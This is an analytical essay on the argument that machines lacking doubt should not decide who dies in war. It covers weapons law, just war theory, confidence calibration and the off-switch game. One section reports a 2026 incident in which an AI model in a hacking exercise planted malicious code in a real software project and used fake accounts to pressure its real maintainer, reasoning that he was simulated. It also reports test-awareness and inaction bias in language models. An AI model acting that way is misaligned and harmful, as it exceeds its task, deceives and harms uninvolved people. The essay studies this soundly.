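# Doubt, Trust and Moral Intuition in Decisions to Let Machines Kill

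## The argument that a machine without doubt should not decide who dies

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armed forces have used simple versions for decades, mostly against incoming missiles and other objects. Small, cheap computers now let a drone recognise objects in its own camera image, and governments, lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether armed forces may use such weapons against people. Much of the dispute concerns error, legal responsibility and the risk of an arms race. Many people also feel that a machine that never doubts should not have the power to kill, and that a soldier's hesitation protects lives.

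In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the 'Right for Machine Hesitation'*, Almeida, Mendonça and Filgueiras (2025), a computer scientist and two political scientists, start from a 1960s warning by Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, against handing morally complex decisions to machines. Whoever decides to take a life must also decide how to do it, under what conditions and when to stop, and they argue that these decisions require moral reflection as well as calculation. Moral decisions, they write, are "deeply tied to the human capacity to hesitate". A machine may run several verification checks before it fires, but they do not consider this hesitation, because algorithmic systems respond by reflex and "cannot pause for ethical reflection".

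They also argue that algorithms, like institutions, set rules that shape what everyone around them does, so soldiers who fight alongside autonomous weapons may stop hesitating too. From this they derive a new human right, the "right to hesitation", but they don't say whether it belongs to the operator or to the person under attack. The essay is short and asserts more than it argues. It offers no case in which a pause changed an outcome, and it treats hesitation as uniquely human without explaining why a machine's extra checks fall short.

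The journalist Jaura (2026), in *The Race to Keep War Under Human Control*, reaches a similar position but concedes more. Jaura writes that a machine "never doubts", and that a brief human hesitation, which armed forces often regard as inefficiency, can be one of the last defences against machine-driven violence. Yet Jaura grants that people obey illegal orders, dehumanise their enemies and kill civilians, and that a precise weapon could do less damage than artillery. For Jaura, the fair comparison is between different systems under real conditions, with bad information and commanders under stress. Since this concedes that human conscience is unreliable, a defence of hesitation has to rest on the claim that conscience sometimes works and that a machine has no substitute for it.

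Jaura moves from doubt to hesitation without noting that they differ. Doubt means treating a question as still open, and so being inclined to check, wait or reconsider. Hesitation is a delay before acting, whether from doubt, fear, conscience or confusion. A frightened soldier, for example, can hesitate without any doubt about the target.

### Autonomous weapons and the human "loop"

Many states share the definition of an autonomous weapon used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). Under this definition, a person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure such things as heat, shape, speed or radio signals. The weapon applies force when the readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. It doesn't need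 to contain artificial intelligence, so landmines and the rapid-fire guns that defend warships against missiles are included. The definition excludes missiles that lock on to a target the operator has already picked, as well as software that only recommends targets to a commander.

Officers and engineers also sort weapons by the place of the human in the "loop" of finding and attacking a target. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives examples:

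- **Human in the loop:** the weapon does nothing until a person acts. A pistol fires when someone pulls the trigger.
- **Human on the loop:** the machine does part of the work while a person watches and can step in, much as a driver can override cruise control.
- **Human out of the loop:** once activated, the weapon selects and attacks targets by itself.

A sentry gun shows how the categories "on the loop" and "out of the loop" overlap. Once a commander switches it on, it fires at anything that moves within a set area. *Warfare* classes the gun as "out of the loop" because it both selects and engages its targets, even though the commander's ability to switch it off resembles supervision. The paper treats the difference between the two categories as one of degree. The US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome interceptors are similarly hard to classify, because a person may be able to override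 them but cannot react as fast as they do.

A human in the loop may not have much control either. Jaura describes an operator who faces hundreds of machine-generated recommendations and has a few seconds to approve them. The operator is allowed to doubt the recommendations but has no time to do so. For the argument about doubt, how a weapon is classified matters less than whether anyone has the time and information to consider that a recommendation to kill might be wrong.

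### Choosing to deploy and choosing a target

Even with a fully autonomous weapon, a person chooses to launch it in a certain area, for a certain period, against certain kinds of target. The weapon then selects a particular target within those limits. Delegation means giving a machine that second choice.

The ICRC argues that because users of an autonomous weapon cannot know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, they must judge in advance whether every strike it might make would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time it is active. A commander can, and often should, have doubts at this stage, but they can only be about a class of possible targets, not about the particular man who drops his rifle twenty minutes after launch.

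*Warfare* stresses that today's weapons are tools, and that a human operator has in every case decided to use them. Critics of the intuition can use this to argue that delegation leaves human doubt in place and only moves it earlier. How well the earlier doubt substitutes for doubt at the moment of the strike depends on how much can change after launch. Very little can change in the few seconds of a missile's approach over open sea, but a great deal can change over an hour in a town.

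### Whom one may kill in war

Just war theory concerns when war is justified and how people may fight it. It starts from the distinction between combatants, whom fighters may aim at, and civilians, whom they may not. This distinction rests on liability to attack, which means having lost, through one's role or conduct, the moral claim not to be attacked. Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable. On the traditional view, which Michael Walzer defended in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), combatants on both sides are liable because they are combatants. Jeff McMahan argued in *Killing in War* (2009) that liability depends on responsibility for an unjust threat, so a soldier who fights justly for a just cause is not liable. A camera might pick out a uniform, which goes some way towards meeting the traditional test, but it cannot record whether the person wearing it is responsible for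 an unjust threat.

Soldiers' liability to attack can also end in a moment, because the law of war forbids attacks on those who surrender or whose wounds have put them out of the fight. In an August 2026 working paper, the ICRC (2026) warned of the risk that autonomous weapons pose to wounded, sick and surrendering combatants, including possible breaches of the rule against giving "no quarter", which means leaving no survivors.

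Under the principle of proportionality, an attack on a legitimate target is still wrong if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage. It may be acceptable to attack a fuel depot beside a market at night but not at noon, when the market is crowded. In the ICRC's view, the legal rules on distinction and proportionality both presuppose human judgement about the specific context.

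A soldier can therefore doubt several things at once: whether a person is a combatant, whether she has surrendered, and whether too many other people are nearby. A soldier with no doubt about any of these may still decline to shoot, but then the issue is the freedom to refuse.

### Autonomous killings on record by late 2026

If mines count as autonomous weapons, weapons incapable of doubt have been killing people for generations. The ICRC notes that states eventually banned anti-personnel mines because of their indiscriminate effects. The recent claims of a "first" autonomous killing concern drones that use AI to search for targets.

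Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, names two cases in Ukraine, one near Bakhmut in 2024 and one in the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. The reporting behind them is uneven in quality.

The earlier case became public on 10 June 2026, when *New Scientist* published an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker. He said Ukrainian forces had sent ten drones to the front in an autonomous "Terminator mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around the middle of 2024, and describes how the drones cut their communications link, searched with onboard AI and struck without a human taking part in the final decision. Tom's Hardware quotes Kokhanovskyy as saying that piloted drones sent to look afterwards found "a couple of soldiers, one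 truck". These reports all rely on his account, and he works in the drone industry. Kyiv has not confirmed the account and officially maintains that it fields no such systems.

If the account is true, machines picked out human beings and killed them, which is the closest match to what the intuition condemns. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports that the drones were set to destroy anything in a given area, so any doubt about who might be there had to come from the people who chose the area, before launch.

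There is more evidence for the Zaporizhzhia case. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station and killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the grounds, from an investigation by *The New York Times*, for thinking that no human was steering. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which gave off radio signals. An unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer inside held images of the terrain and code that, according to the experts who examined it, showed what kinds of target the drone would recognise and attack. These findings come from Ukrainian officials, investigators and drone experts, and so from one side in the war. The newspaper's reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, but the article does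 not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people.

It is fairly clear that operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, where its software was to find propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), it failed to get around a building and blew up beside it before reaching the tanks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz rightly concludes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but the machine did not select a victim either. The three died because of a flying error on a mission that people had aimed at a petrol station in a city. A pilot with a live picture might have seen them and turned away, or might have hit the same building. The deaths are therefore much better evidence of the danger of launching such weapons among civilians than of the danger of letting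 a machine without doubt decide who dies.

An older case offers even weaker evidence. In March 2021, a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made drones in Libya could attack without a data link to an operator, but left it unclear whether they had killed anyone, according to Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021). Activists at the November 2026 UN conference, which extended treaty talks to 2028, said that drones able to strike independently had appeared in select instances but not yet widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). There is too little evidence to show whether such weapons kill wrongly more often than soldiers do.

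### The argument in five premises

Neither Almeida and colleagues nor Jaura set out their reasoning formally. A version that keeps what they have in common runs as follows:

1. It seems wrong to give lethal authority to an agent that cannot doubt.
2. Machines cannot doubt in the relevant sense.
3. Human hesitation prevents wrongful or regrettable killing.
4. The intuition in premise 1 is evidence of a sound moral principle.
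5. That principle outweighs what delegation would gain.

The conclusion is that people should not let machines choose whom to kill. It does not apply to a gun that shoots down missiles, unless using it is likely to kill people.

Premise 1 is only a claim about how things seem to people. It would be false if few people had this reaction, or if something else were troubling them, such as killing at a distance or the lack of anyone to blame. In the second case, opponents of autonomous weapons would do better to argue from those concerns directly.

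If engineers could build a machine that doubts, one that looks again and waits before deciding, the intuition that a machine without doubt should not decide who dies could be sound and still not apply to it. Doubt would then be a design requirement, and a weapon that met it would escape the objection.

Premise 3 is a claim about what happens in war, so evidence could show that it is false. Hesitation might save few lives, or it might lead to as many deaths as it prevents, because the people a soldier is protecting can die when he waits too long. If so, defenders of the argument could no longer appeal to the lives that hesitation saves. They would have to maintain that killing without doubt is wrong in itself, even where it leads to fewer wrongful deaths.

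A moral intuition is a moral judgement that seems true to someone who has not inferred it from an argument. According to premise 4, the fact that it seems true is evidence that it is true. If the intuition comes from unfamiliarity with the technology, or from films about killer robots, it is poor evidence for any principle. The claim that hesitation saves lives could still be true, but because it is about results, it would not count against a machine that achieved better ones.

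Finally, the principle might be sound and still be outweighed by the benefits of delegation. Jaura lists these as more precise strikes, weapons that keep working when the enemy jams their radio links, defences that react faster than any human, and fewer soldiers in danger. If these benefits were large enough, the principle could still justify limits on where and for how long armed forces use autonomous weapons, but not a complete ban on letting the weapons select people as targets.

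## What doubt is and whether a machine can have it

Premise 2 is that machines cannot doubt in the relevant sense. Almeida and colleagues support it by contrasting a machine's verification checks with a human's pause for reflection. Whether that contrast holds depends on what doubt is and what it is about.

In *The Fixation of Belief* (1877), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described doubt by what it does. He treated a belief as a habit that guides action, and doubt as an uneasy state that we struggle to escape by reaching a belief. He called this struggle inquiry, and said it stops once we reach a belief, whether or not that belief is true. He added that merely phrasing a sentence as a question doesn't start an inquiry, because something has to unsettle us first.

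In this account, doubt involves both unease and a push to inquire. Doubt in the sense of treating a question as still open includes only the push to inquire, which a machine might have without the unease.

### Uncertainty, doubt, hesitation and reconsideration

Uncertainty is a degree of belief in a claim short of full certainty. People are uncertain about nearly everything, usually without inquiring further. A gunner may know that one shell in fifty is a dud, load the next one and think no more about it. People also inquire when they are almost certain. A soldier who is almost sure that her rifle is empty still opens the chamber to look. Peirce might have called this drill, since nothing has unsettled her, but she still treats the question as open.

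Doubt does not always delay action. A pilot ten minutes from a target who is no longer sure that the building is a barracks can radio for confirmation while flying on at the same speed. If the answer arrives in time, an observer will see no hesitation. People can also hesitate without doubt, as a frightened soldier might.

Reconsideration means going back over a decision already made. Doubt often prompts it, but a rule can too. An officer who rereads a target file every hour because orders require it may never suspect a mistake. Doubt can also occur without reconsideration, as when a sentry is unsure about a stranger at the gate and has no earlier decision to revisit.

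Whether the doubt is factual or moral matters as much. A soldier watching a man on a roof can ask whether he is armed, which is factual doubt, and whether she should kill him even if he is, which is moral doubt. If the man is plainly an enemy fighter, asleep beside his rifle, she may have no factual doubt left and still wonder whether to shoot someone she could capture. A better camera would not help her decide. At a checkpoint, she may have only factual doubt. She is sure that she may shoot the driver if he is carrying a bomb and must not if he isn't, so a better camera would help.

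Almeida and colleagues are concerned with moral doubt. Engineers who reply that their weapon double-checks its targets are addressing factual doubt, so their reply can be true without answering the objection.

### Calibrated confidence and declining to classify

An image recogniser in a drone typically gives each object a score between 0 and 1 for each category it knows. The score is a useful measure of uncertainty only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches the share of cases in which the label is right. If calibrated software labels a thousand objects "rifle" with a score of 0.9, about nine hundred should be rifles. Calibration differs from accuracy. If half the men in view carry rifles, software that gives every man a score of 0.5 for carrying one is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the operator distinguish the armed men from the unarmed.

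A score is not doubt, even when it is well calibrated. A weapon that scores a target at 0.6 and attacks whatever scores highest is uncertain, but it doesn't treat the question as open. For that, the score has to change what the weapon does. Engineers can program it to leave anything below a set score unclassified, move the camera for a second look, or send the picture to a person and wait. They can also make it run the recogniser on each new image until impact and break off if the score falls, which is a form of reconsideration. Hesitation is the easiest of the four to build, since any timer produces a delay.

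So a machine can have factual doubt, at least by this functional test. But its confidence score tends to be unreliable where it matters most. Many recognisers divide their confidence among a fixed list of categories so that the scores add up to one. If the list contains only "tank", "truck" and "bus", the software has to classify a combine harvester as one of them, and may call it a tank with a score of 0.97. Engineers usually measure calibration on images from the same collection as the training images, and a good result there is weak evidence that the scores will be reliable in smoke or mud, or against an enemy who uses decoys. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019), in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*, proved that a common type of neural network can become almost completely confident on inputs far enough from its training data.

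Language models have a related weakness. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 of them on questions they should have declined to answer, such as ones that rested on a false premise or left out a necessary fact. Larger models were hardly better at declining, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models worse at it. Those models are now more than a year old, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable machine will be better at noticing when it should not answer.

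A soldier who sees a harvester for the first time may be confidently wrong about it, just as a recogniser may, but the soldier can also think "I don't know what that is". A recogniser can give that answer only if an engineer has provided for it. Engineers do build detectors for unfamiliar inputs, but these can miss kinds of input that nobody anticipated.

### Why an uncertain machine would let a human stop it

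Asking a human is the closest machine counterpart to moral doubt, because the machine can be unsure whether people would want the act at all. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when a machine has reason to ask. In its model, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what the human wants. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to stop it.

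They work with continuous probability distributions, but two possible outcomes are enough to show the idea. Suppose the machine assigns equal probability to an act being worth +10 or −20 to the human. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−20) = −5 on average, and abstaining is worth 0. If the machine defers to a human who always judges correctly, she allows the good act and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = +5 on average. If she errs one time in ten, she blocks a tenth of the good acts and allows a tenth of the bad ones, so deferring is worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−2) = +3.5.

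The table repeats the calculation for a machine that is 95% confident of the +10 and for one that is certain of it.

| The machine's choice | 50% confident | 95% confident | Certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −5 | +8.5 | +10 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to an accurate human | +5 | +9.5 | +10 |
| Defer to a human who errs one time in ten | +3.5 | +8.45 | +9 |

A machine that is certain gains nothing by deferring to an accurate human and loses a point by deferring to a fallible one. A machine that is 95% confident still does very slightly better by ignoring the fallible human. The gain from deferring to an accurate human, compared with the machine's next best choice, is the smaller of the expected good it would give up by abstaining and the expected harm it would risk by acting. At even odds these are 0.5 × 10 = 5 and 0.5 × 20 = 10, so the gain is 5. If the machine gives no weight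 to the possibility of harm, the expected harm is zero and so is the gain.

Calibration therefore affects safety. Suppose the machine reports 95% confidence when it is right only half the time. It will bypass the fallible human because it calculates an expected value of +8.5, but it will average −5, whereas deferring would have averaged +3.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

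Deferring also helps only if the human's judgment is reliable enough. With the 50% machine, each extra percentage point of human error lowers the value of deferring by 0.15, so deferring becomes worse than abstaining once the human errs more than a third of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also show that if the human's choice is unrelated to the value of the act, the machine never does better by deferring than by acting or abstaining, whichever is better. An operator with a few seconds for each of several hundred recommendations is close to that case.

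The model has further limits when applied to weapons. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explicitly assumes that the human knows what the act is worth and the robot does not. In war, an operator looking at the same blurred picture as the machine may know no more about the man in it. The value in the model is also the act's value to the human who holds the switch, so a machine that defers perfectly to a commander who wants a massacre will carry one out. Its doubts are about what the commander wants, which is different from doubting whether the killing is right.

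Armed forces want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam the link to an operator. With the payoffs above and a fallible operator available, the machine would refer the decision whenever its confidence lay between about 18% and 95%. Without the link it can only act or abstain, and acting is the better choice once its confidence passes two thirds. It would therefore attack in every case between 67% and 95% that it would otherwise have referred to the operator, though it is no more certain than before. How certain one must be before attacking is a moral question that the arithmetic does not settle, but the example shows that a machine's doubt can lose much of its protective effect when no operator can be reached.

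### A machine that deliberates forever

Another argument, based on the halting problem, is that a machine could enter moral doubt but might never come out of it. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, one could build a program around it that loops forever if the checker predicts it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts it will loop. The checker would be wrong about this program whatever it predicted, so it cannot exist.

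Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, applies the result to a drone on its way to destroy enemy aircraft. The drone has learned from examples of human conduct that it should destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. It has already chosen to strike and locked its course when civilians gather beside the target, apparently as human shields. It must now decide again. No checker can guarantee in advance that it will finish deciding, and the earlier decision stays in force while it computes, so the drone may kill the civilians without having decided to.

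The mathematics does not support so strong a conclusion. Turing's theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but engineers need a guarantee for only one, and they can design that program so that a guarantee is possible. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) put forward an earlier version of the argument in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics*, but they point out that some programs, such as those without certain kinds of loop, can easily be seen to stop. They also concede that the impossible cases might be rare and contrived. They recommend that makers of autonomous machines supply a computer-checkable proof that the software meets its specification, which would make no sense if such proofs were never possible.

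Passamonti anticipates this objection and replies that a machine that learns its morals from data is inscrutable, so nobody can tell which decisions it will fail to reach. But a machine can be hard to interpret and still always stop. A standard image-recognition network, for example, performs a fixed number of arithmetic steps on each picture and then stops. Passamonti also assumes that a human operator "would always decide on a new action", but people in combat sometimes freeze, and Englert and colleagues are careful to make no claim about what a human could do.

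A time limit solves most of the remaining problem. Engineers can give the drone two seconds to decide and have it break off the attack if it reaches no decision by then. The timer works whether or not the moral reasoning would ever have finished. Passamonti's drone was dangerous because its default was to carry on with the strike. If its default were to hold fire, it would spare the civilians even if it never reached a decision.

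A deadline still doesn't ensure that the machine does the right thing, only that it does something in time. Englert and colleagues note that a time limit only makes the right choice harder to find. A cautious default can also harm people. In one of their scenarios, a robot must keep an engineer locked up until it has worked out whether her railway software is malicious, so it could imprison an innocent woman indefinitely. A drone guarding a convoy under attack could let people die by holding fire, and an unguided bomb has no default to fall back on once an aircraft has released it.

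Passamonti would also deny that falling back on a default is acting morally, since a moral agent has to make a new decision when it learns new facts. That may be true, but it leaves the argument much weaker, because the argument is now about whether the machine acts for moral reasons and no longer about whether its indecision will kill people.

### Evidence from language models

The drones reported so far in Ukraine recognise objects but do not reason about the ethics of killing. Researchers can test the moral judgments of language models more easily than those of other machines, because language models answer questions in words. At first sight, the results suggest that language models are too hesitant.

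*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with 285 people in the United States on 22 dilemmas. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In the moral dilemmas, which included whether to expose wrongdoing at work, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. The bias also appeared in two further studies, one of which used everyday conflicts from the forum Reddit.

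Cheung and colleagues also found that most of the models leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A model inclined to do nothing may therefore not be a good candidate for a weapon that holds its fire. Someone in real doubt about whether to report a colleague doesn't change sides because a friend asks "Should you keep quiet?" instead of "Should you speak up?" The models' caution seems to come from the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In Llama 3.1, the biases were strong in the chatbot version but not in the one without that training.

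In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) separated a preference for inaction from a view about the outcome. In one of their 218 paired scenarios, a friend is ready to put down a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend waits for an instruction, and the question is whether to give it. In the second, the friend will go ahead unless someone objects, and the question is whether to stop him. Someone who answers "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die in the second. Eight models, most of them small or old by late 2026, answered "no" both times in between 6% and 55% of the scenarios. The larger model in each family did so less often. For Llama, the rate was 11% for the large model and 49% for the small one. These rates overstate the problem in ordinary cases, because Lee and colleagues chose scenarios on which moral theories disagree.

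A weapon whose software had this bias would hold its fire if the question were "Shall I attack?" but continue attacking if it were "Shall I break off?" As with Passamonti's drone, what happens to the people below depends on the default, and a decision to hold fire may not reflect any assessment of them.

In those experiments, models only had to give answers. When models carry out long tasks by themselves, they may not act on the judgments they state. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project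 and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the exercise. No real-world harm followed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations.

In its written reasoning, the model had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the simulation. In AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a running summary of what it has done. The researchers cut the record off just before the attack and added evidence to the summary that the maintainer was real and outside the exercise.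 They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation directly.

After about four such edits, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every trial. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would hurt real people. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in only three of them.

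In many of the attacks, the models seem never to have considered whether the act was wrong, rather than judging it wrong and doing it anyway, as people do. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained explicit reasoning about real-world harm. The models can give the right judgment when someone asks, but nothing in the task prompts them to. Peirce held that a belief is a habit that guides action, so on his account an answer given only when someone asks is hardly a belief.

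In other runs, something much like doubt did occur, but it didn't prevent an attack. Claude Opus 5, another Anthropic model, wrote that it should reconsider given the risk to real people. It listed evidence for and against the maintainer being part of the exercise, investigated further, decided that the maintainer was simulated, and attacked. That sequence has the parts of inquiry as Peirce described it, which ends when a belief is settled, whether or not the belief is true. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", because all the clearly invalid arguments they found pointed the same way. Mythos 5, for example, often inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI, though a human programmer who used such an assistant would have the same file. Anthropic had already described similar "biased reasoning" in earlier incidents, in which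 Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet.

Applying this to weapons calls for caution, because the experiments concerned hacking exercises and rely on the models' written reasoning, which may not reveal what drives their behaviour. Later models also did better. Across 100 other simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the later Anthropic models also suspected far more often that someone was testing their alignment (whether they would act as intended), so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement would last outside a test.

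A machine's restraint can also be mistaken for doubt. When Mythos 5 did not go through with an attack, what stopped it, according to its written reasoning, was usually a practical obstacle, such as being unable to open an account. For Opus 5, it was mostly harm or the limits of its task. A log that recorded only whether each attack took place would miss this difference. Anyone testing a weapon for doubt would have the same problem, and would have to change the evidence the machine receives and see whether it stops, since asking it whether it ought to stop is a poor substitute.

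### Whether doubt has to be felt

A defender of premise 2 can accept that machines repeat observations, withhold classifications and request help, but argue that none of this is doubt because the machine feels no unease. This fits Peirce's view of doubt as an irritation. Whether any machine has feelings is an open question, but we can assume for the sake of argument that weapons have none.

If the point of doubt is to protect people, the feeling itself does not seem to matter. Suppose one guard at a gate feels sick with unease about an approaching figure but fires anyway. Another guard, a machine that feels nothing, registers that the figure might be a child and waits for a clearer view. The person approaching has good reason to prefer the machine. People do not usually demand unease from soldiers either. An officer who calmly checks each target, and calls off the attack when a check fails,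 doubts in the way that matters to the people she might kill, even if she never feels uneasy.

The feeling may still be useful. Unease is unpleasant and hard to switch off, so it can make a soldier reconsider a question that his orders, or his own wish to finish the job, had settled. It can also arise over something nobody told him to look for. A confidence threshold is a number in a file, and a commander who thinks the weapon holds fire too often can quickly lower that number for every drone in the fleet. These differences are serious, but they are differences in how persistent and wide-ranging the doubt is, and engineers could in principle increase both, for example by locking the threshold. People also learn to ignore their unease, and armies can train them to.

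The functional account leaves out moral doubt about the aim itself. The officer who checks her targets can also wonder whether the war, the order or the killing of this particular man is right, and can treat that question as open even when everyone above her considers it closed. The machine in the off-switch model can question only whether it has understood what its human wants. Opus 5 came closer to moral doubt when it wrote about the risk of harm to real people, but it investigated whether the maintainer was real. Premise 2 is therefore false if it means that no machine can treat a question of fact as open. It is more plausible as a claim that today's machines lack moral doubt, because there is evidence that their moral judgments change with the wording of a question or fail to govern what they do.

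## How much doubt should forbid an attack

A machine that can represent uncertainty about a fact still needs a rule for when that uncertainty should stop it from firing, and so does a soldier. The law of war contains such a rule but does not give the numerical threshold an engineer would need to program it.

### The legal rule on doubt

The rule comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50(1), anyone whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52(3) covers objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether the enemy is using one for military action, an attacker must presume that it is not. This presumption doesn't cover an abandoned barracks, because its normal purpose isn't civilian.

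Article 57 of the Protocol also sets out what attackers must do about their doubts. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not.

None of these articles defines how much doubt counts. If any doubt were enough, soldiers could hardly ever fire, so several states stated their own interpretations when they joined the treaty. The British statement, printed in the ICRC's *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998), applies the rule on persons only when "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the information reasonably available, and does not let the rule override the commander's duty to protect the troops. France made the same point about troops in 2001, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, but did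 not require the doubt to be substantial. Canada and Germany declared that nobody should judge a commander's decision with hindsight.

The United States never joined the Protocol. Until 2023, its Defense Department's Law of War Manual denied that customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, contained any presumption of civilian status. The older text warned that a presumption might demand more certainty than "the realities of war" allow, according to *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, a series on the West Point legal blog Articles of War. It also warned that fighters might pose as civilians to benefit from a presumption, which could increase the danger to civilians.

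On 31 July 2023 the Department of Defense reversed its position. The revised text, quoted by Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts in Articles of War, requires commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected "unless the information available at the time indicates" that they are military objectives. The wording is broader than the Protocol's because it applies to all objects, not only those that normally serve civilian purposes. Duke University's *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the change could endanger civilians and warfighters alike. In its announcement, the Department responded to such worries by affirming that commanders may still act "at the speed of relevance" on good-faith assessments.

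The stronger complaint is that "indicates" doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be. The law professor Arthur van Coller reports two versions of this complaint in a survey of the debate for Articles of War. Brian Cox objects that there is almost always some doubt about a target, so a lawyer cannot usefully tell a commander to presume civilian status without saying how much certainty would overcome the presumption. Geoffrey Corn argues that the lack of a standard of proof undermines the presumption's value. Van Coller would drop the language of presumption and tell soldiers to treat a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian until they can make a good-faith decision. This is clearer about what to do while in doubt, but it doesn't specify how small the doubt must be before soldiers may attack.

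### Deriving a certainty threshold

A certainty threshold is how probable it must be that a target is legitimate before one may attack. One way to find it is to compare the expected losses from the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a person is a combatant, *W* the loss from killing a civilian, and *M* the loss from sparing a combatant.

An attack goes wrong if the person is a civilian, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *W*. Holding fire goes wrong if the person is a combatant, so its expected loss is *p* × *M*. Attacking has the smaller expected loss when

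(1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*

and adding *pW* to both sides and dividing by (*W* + *M*) gives

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two losses. If killing a civilian is 20 times as bad as letting a combatant go, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%.

| Case | *W* | *M* | Attack only if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both mistakes equally bad | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Killing a civilian 20 times as bad | 20 | 1 | 95% |
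| Killing a civilian 100 times as bad | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| The combatant, if spared, will kill many people | 20 | 40 | 33% |

The formula also gives the ratio of harms that a threshold implies. A commander who sets the threshold at 80% is treating a civilian's death as four times as bad as a combatant's escape, since 0.8/0.2 = 4, even if he has never thought about the ratio.

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, object that a single level of "certain enough" does not reflect how armed forces select targets. The formula allows for this because *M* varies from case to case. A guard at a checkpoint may die if he waits, which raises *M* and lowers the threshold, much as the British and French statements allow. A drone that waits usually risks only itself, which lowers *M*. If *M* falls from 1 to 0.2, the threshold rises from 95% to 99%. An autonomous weapon should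 therefore often have to be more certain than a soldier in the same place, unless it is defending people.

The derivation assumes that the attacker must either shoot or hold fire for good, but often the attacker can look again first. Suppose that *p* is 97%, with *W* at 20 and *M* at 1. Attacking has an expected loss of 0.6 and holding fire 0.97, so the formula favours attacking. But a second look that settled the matter would remove the whole expected loss of 0.6, and would be worth taking whenever the expected loss from the delay was smaller. A weapon that fires as soon as its score passes 95% never takes a second look. Article 57 requires one wherever it is feasible, and according to a post on automation for Articles of War, the meaning of "feasible" has kept changing as new methods appear. An attacker with better sensors therefore has a greater duty to use them.

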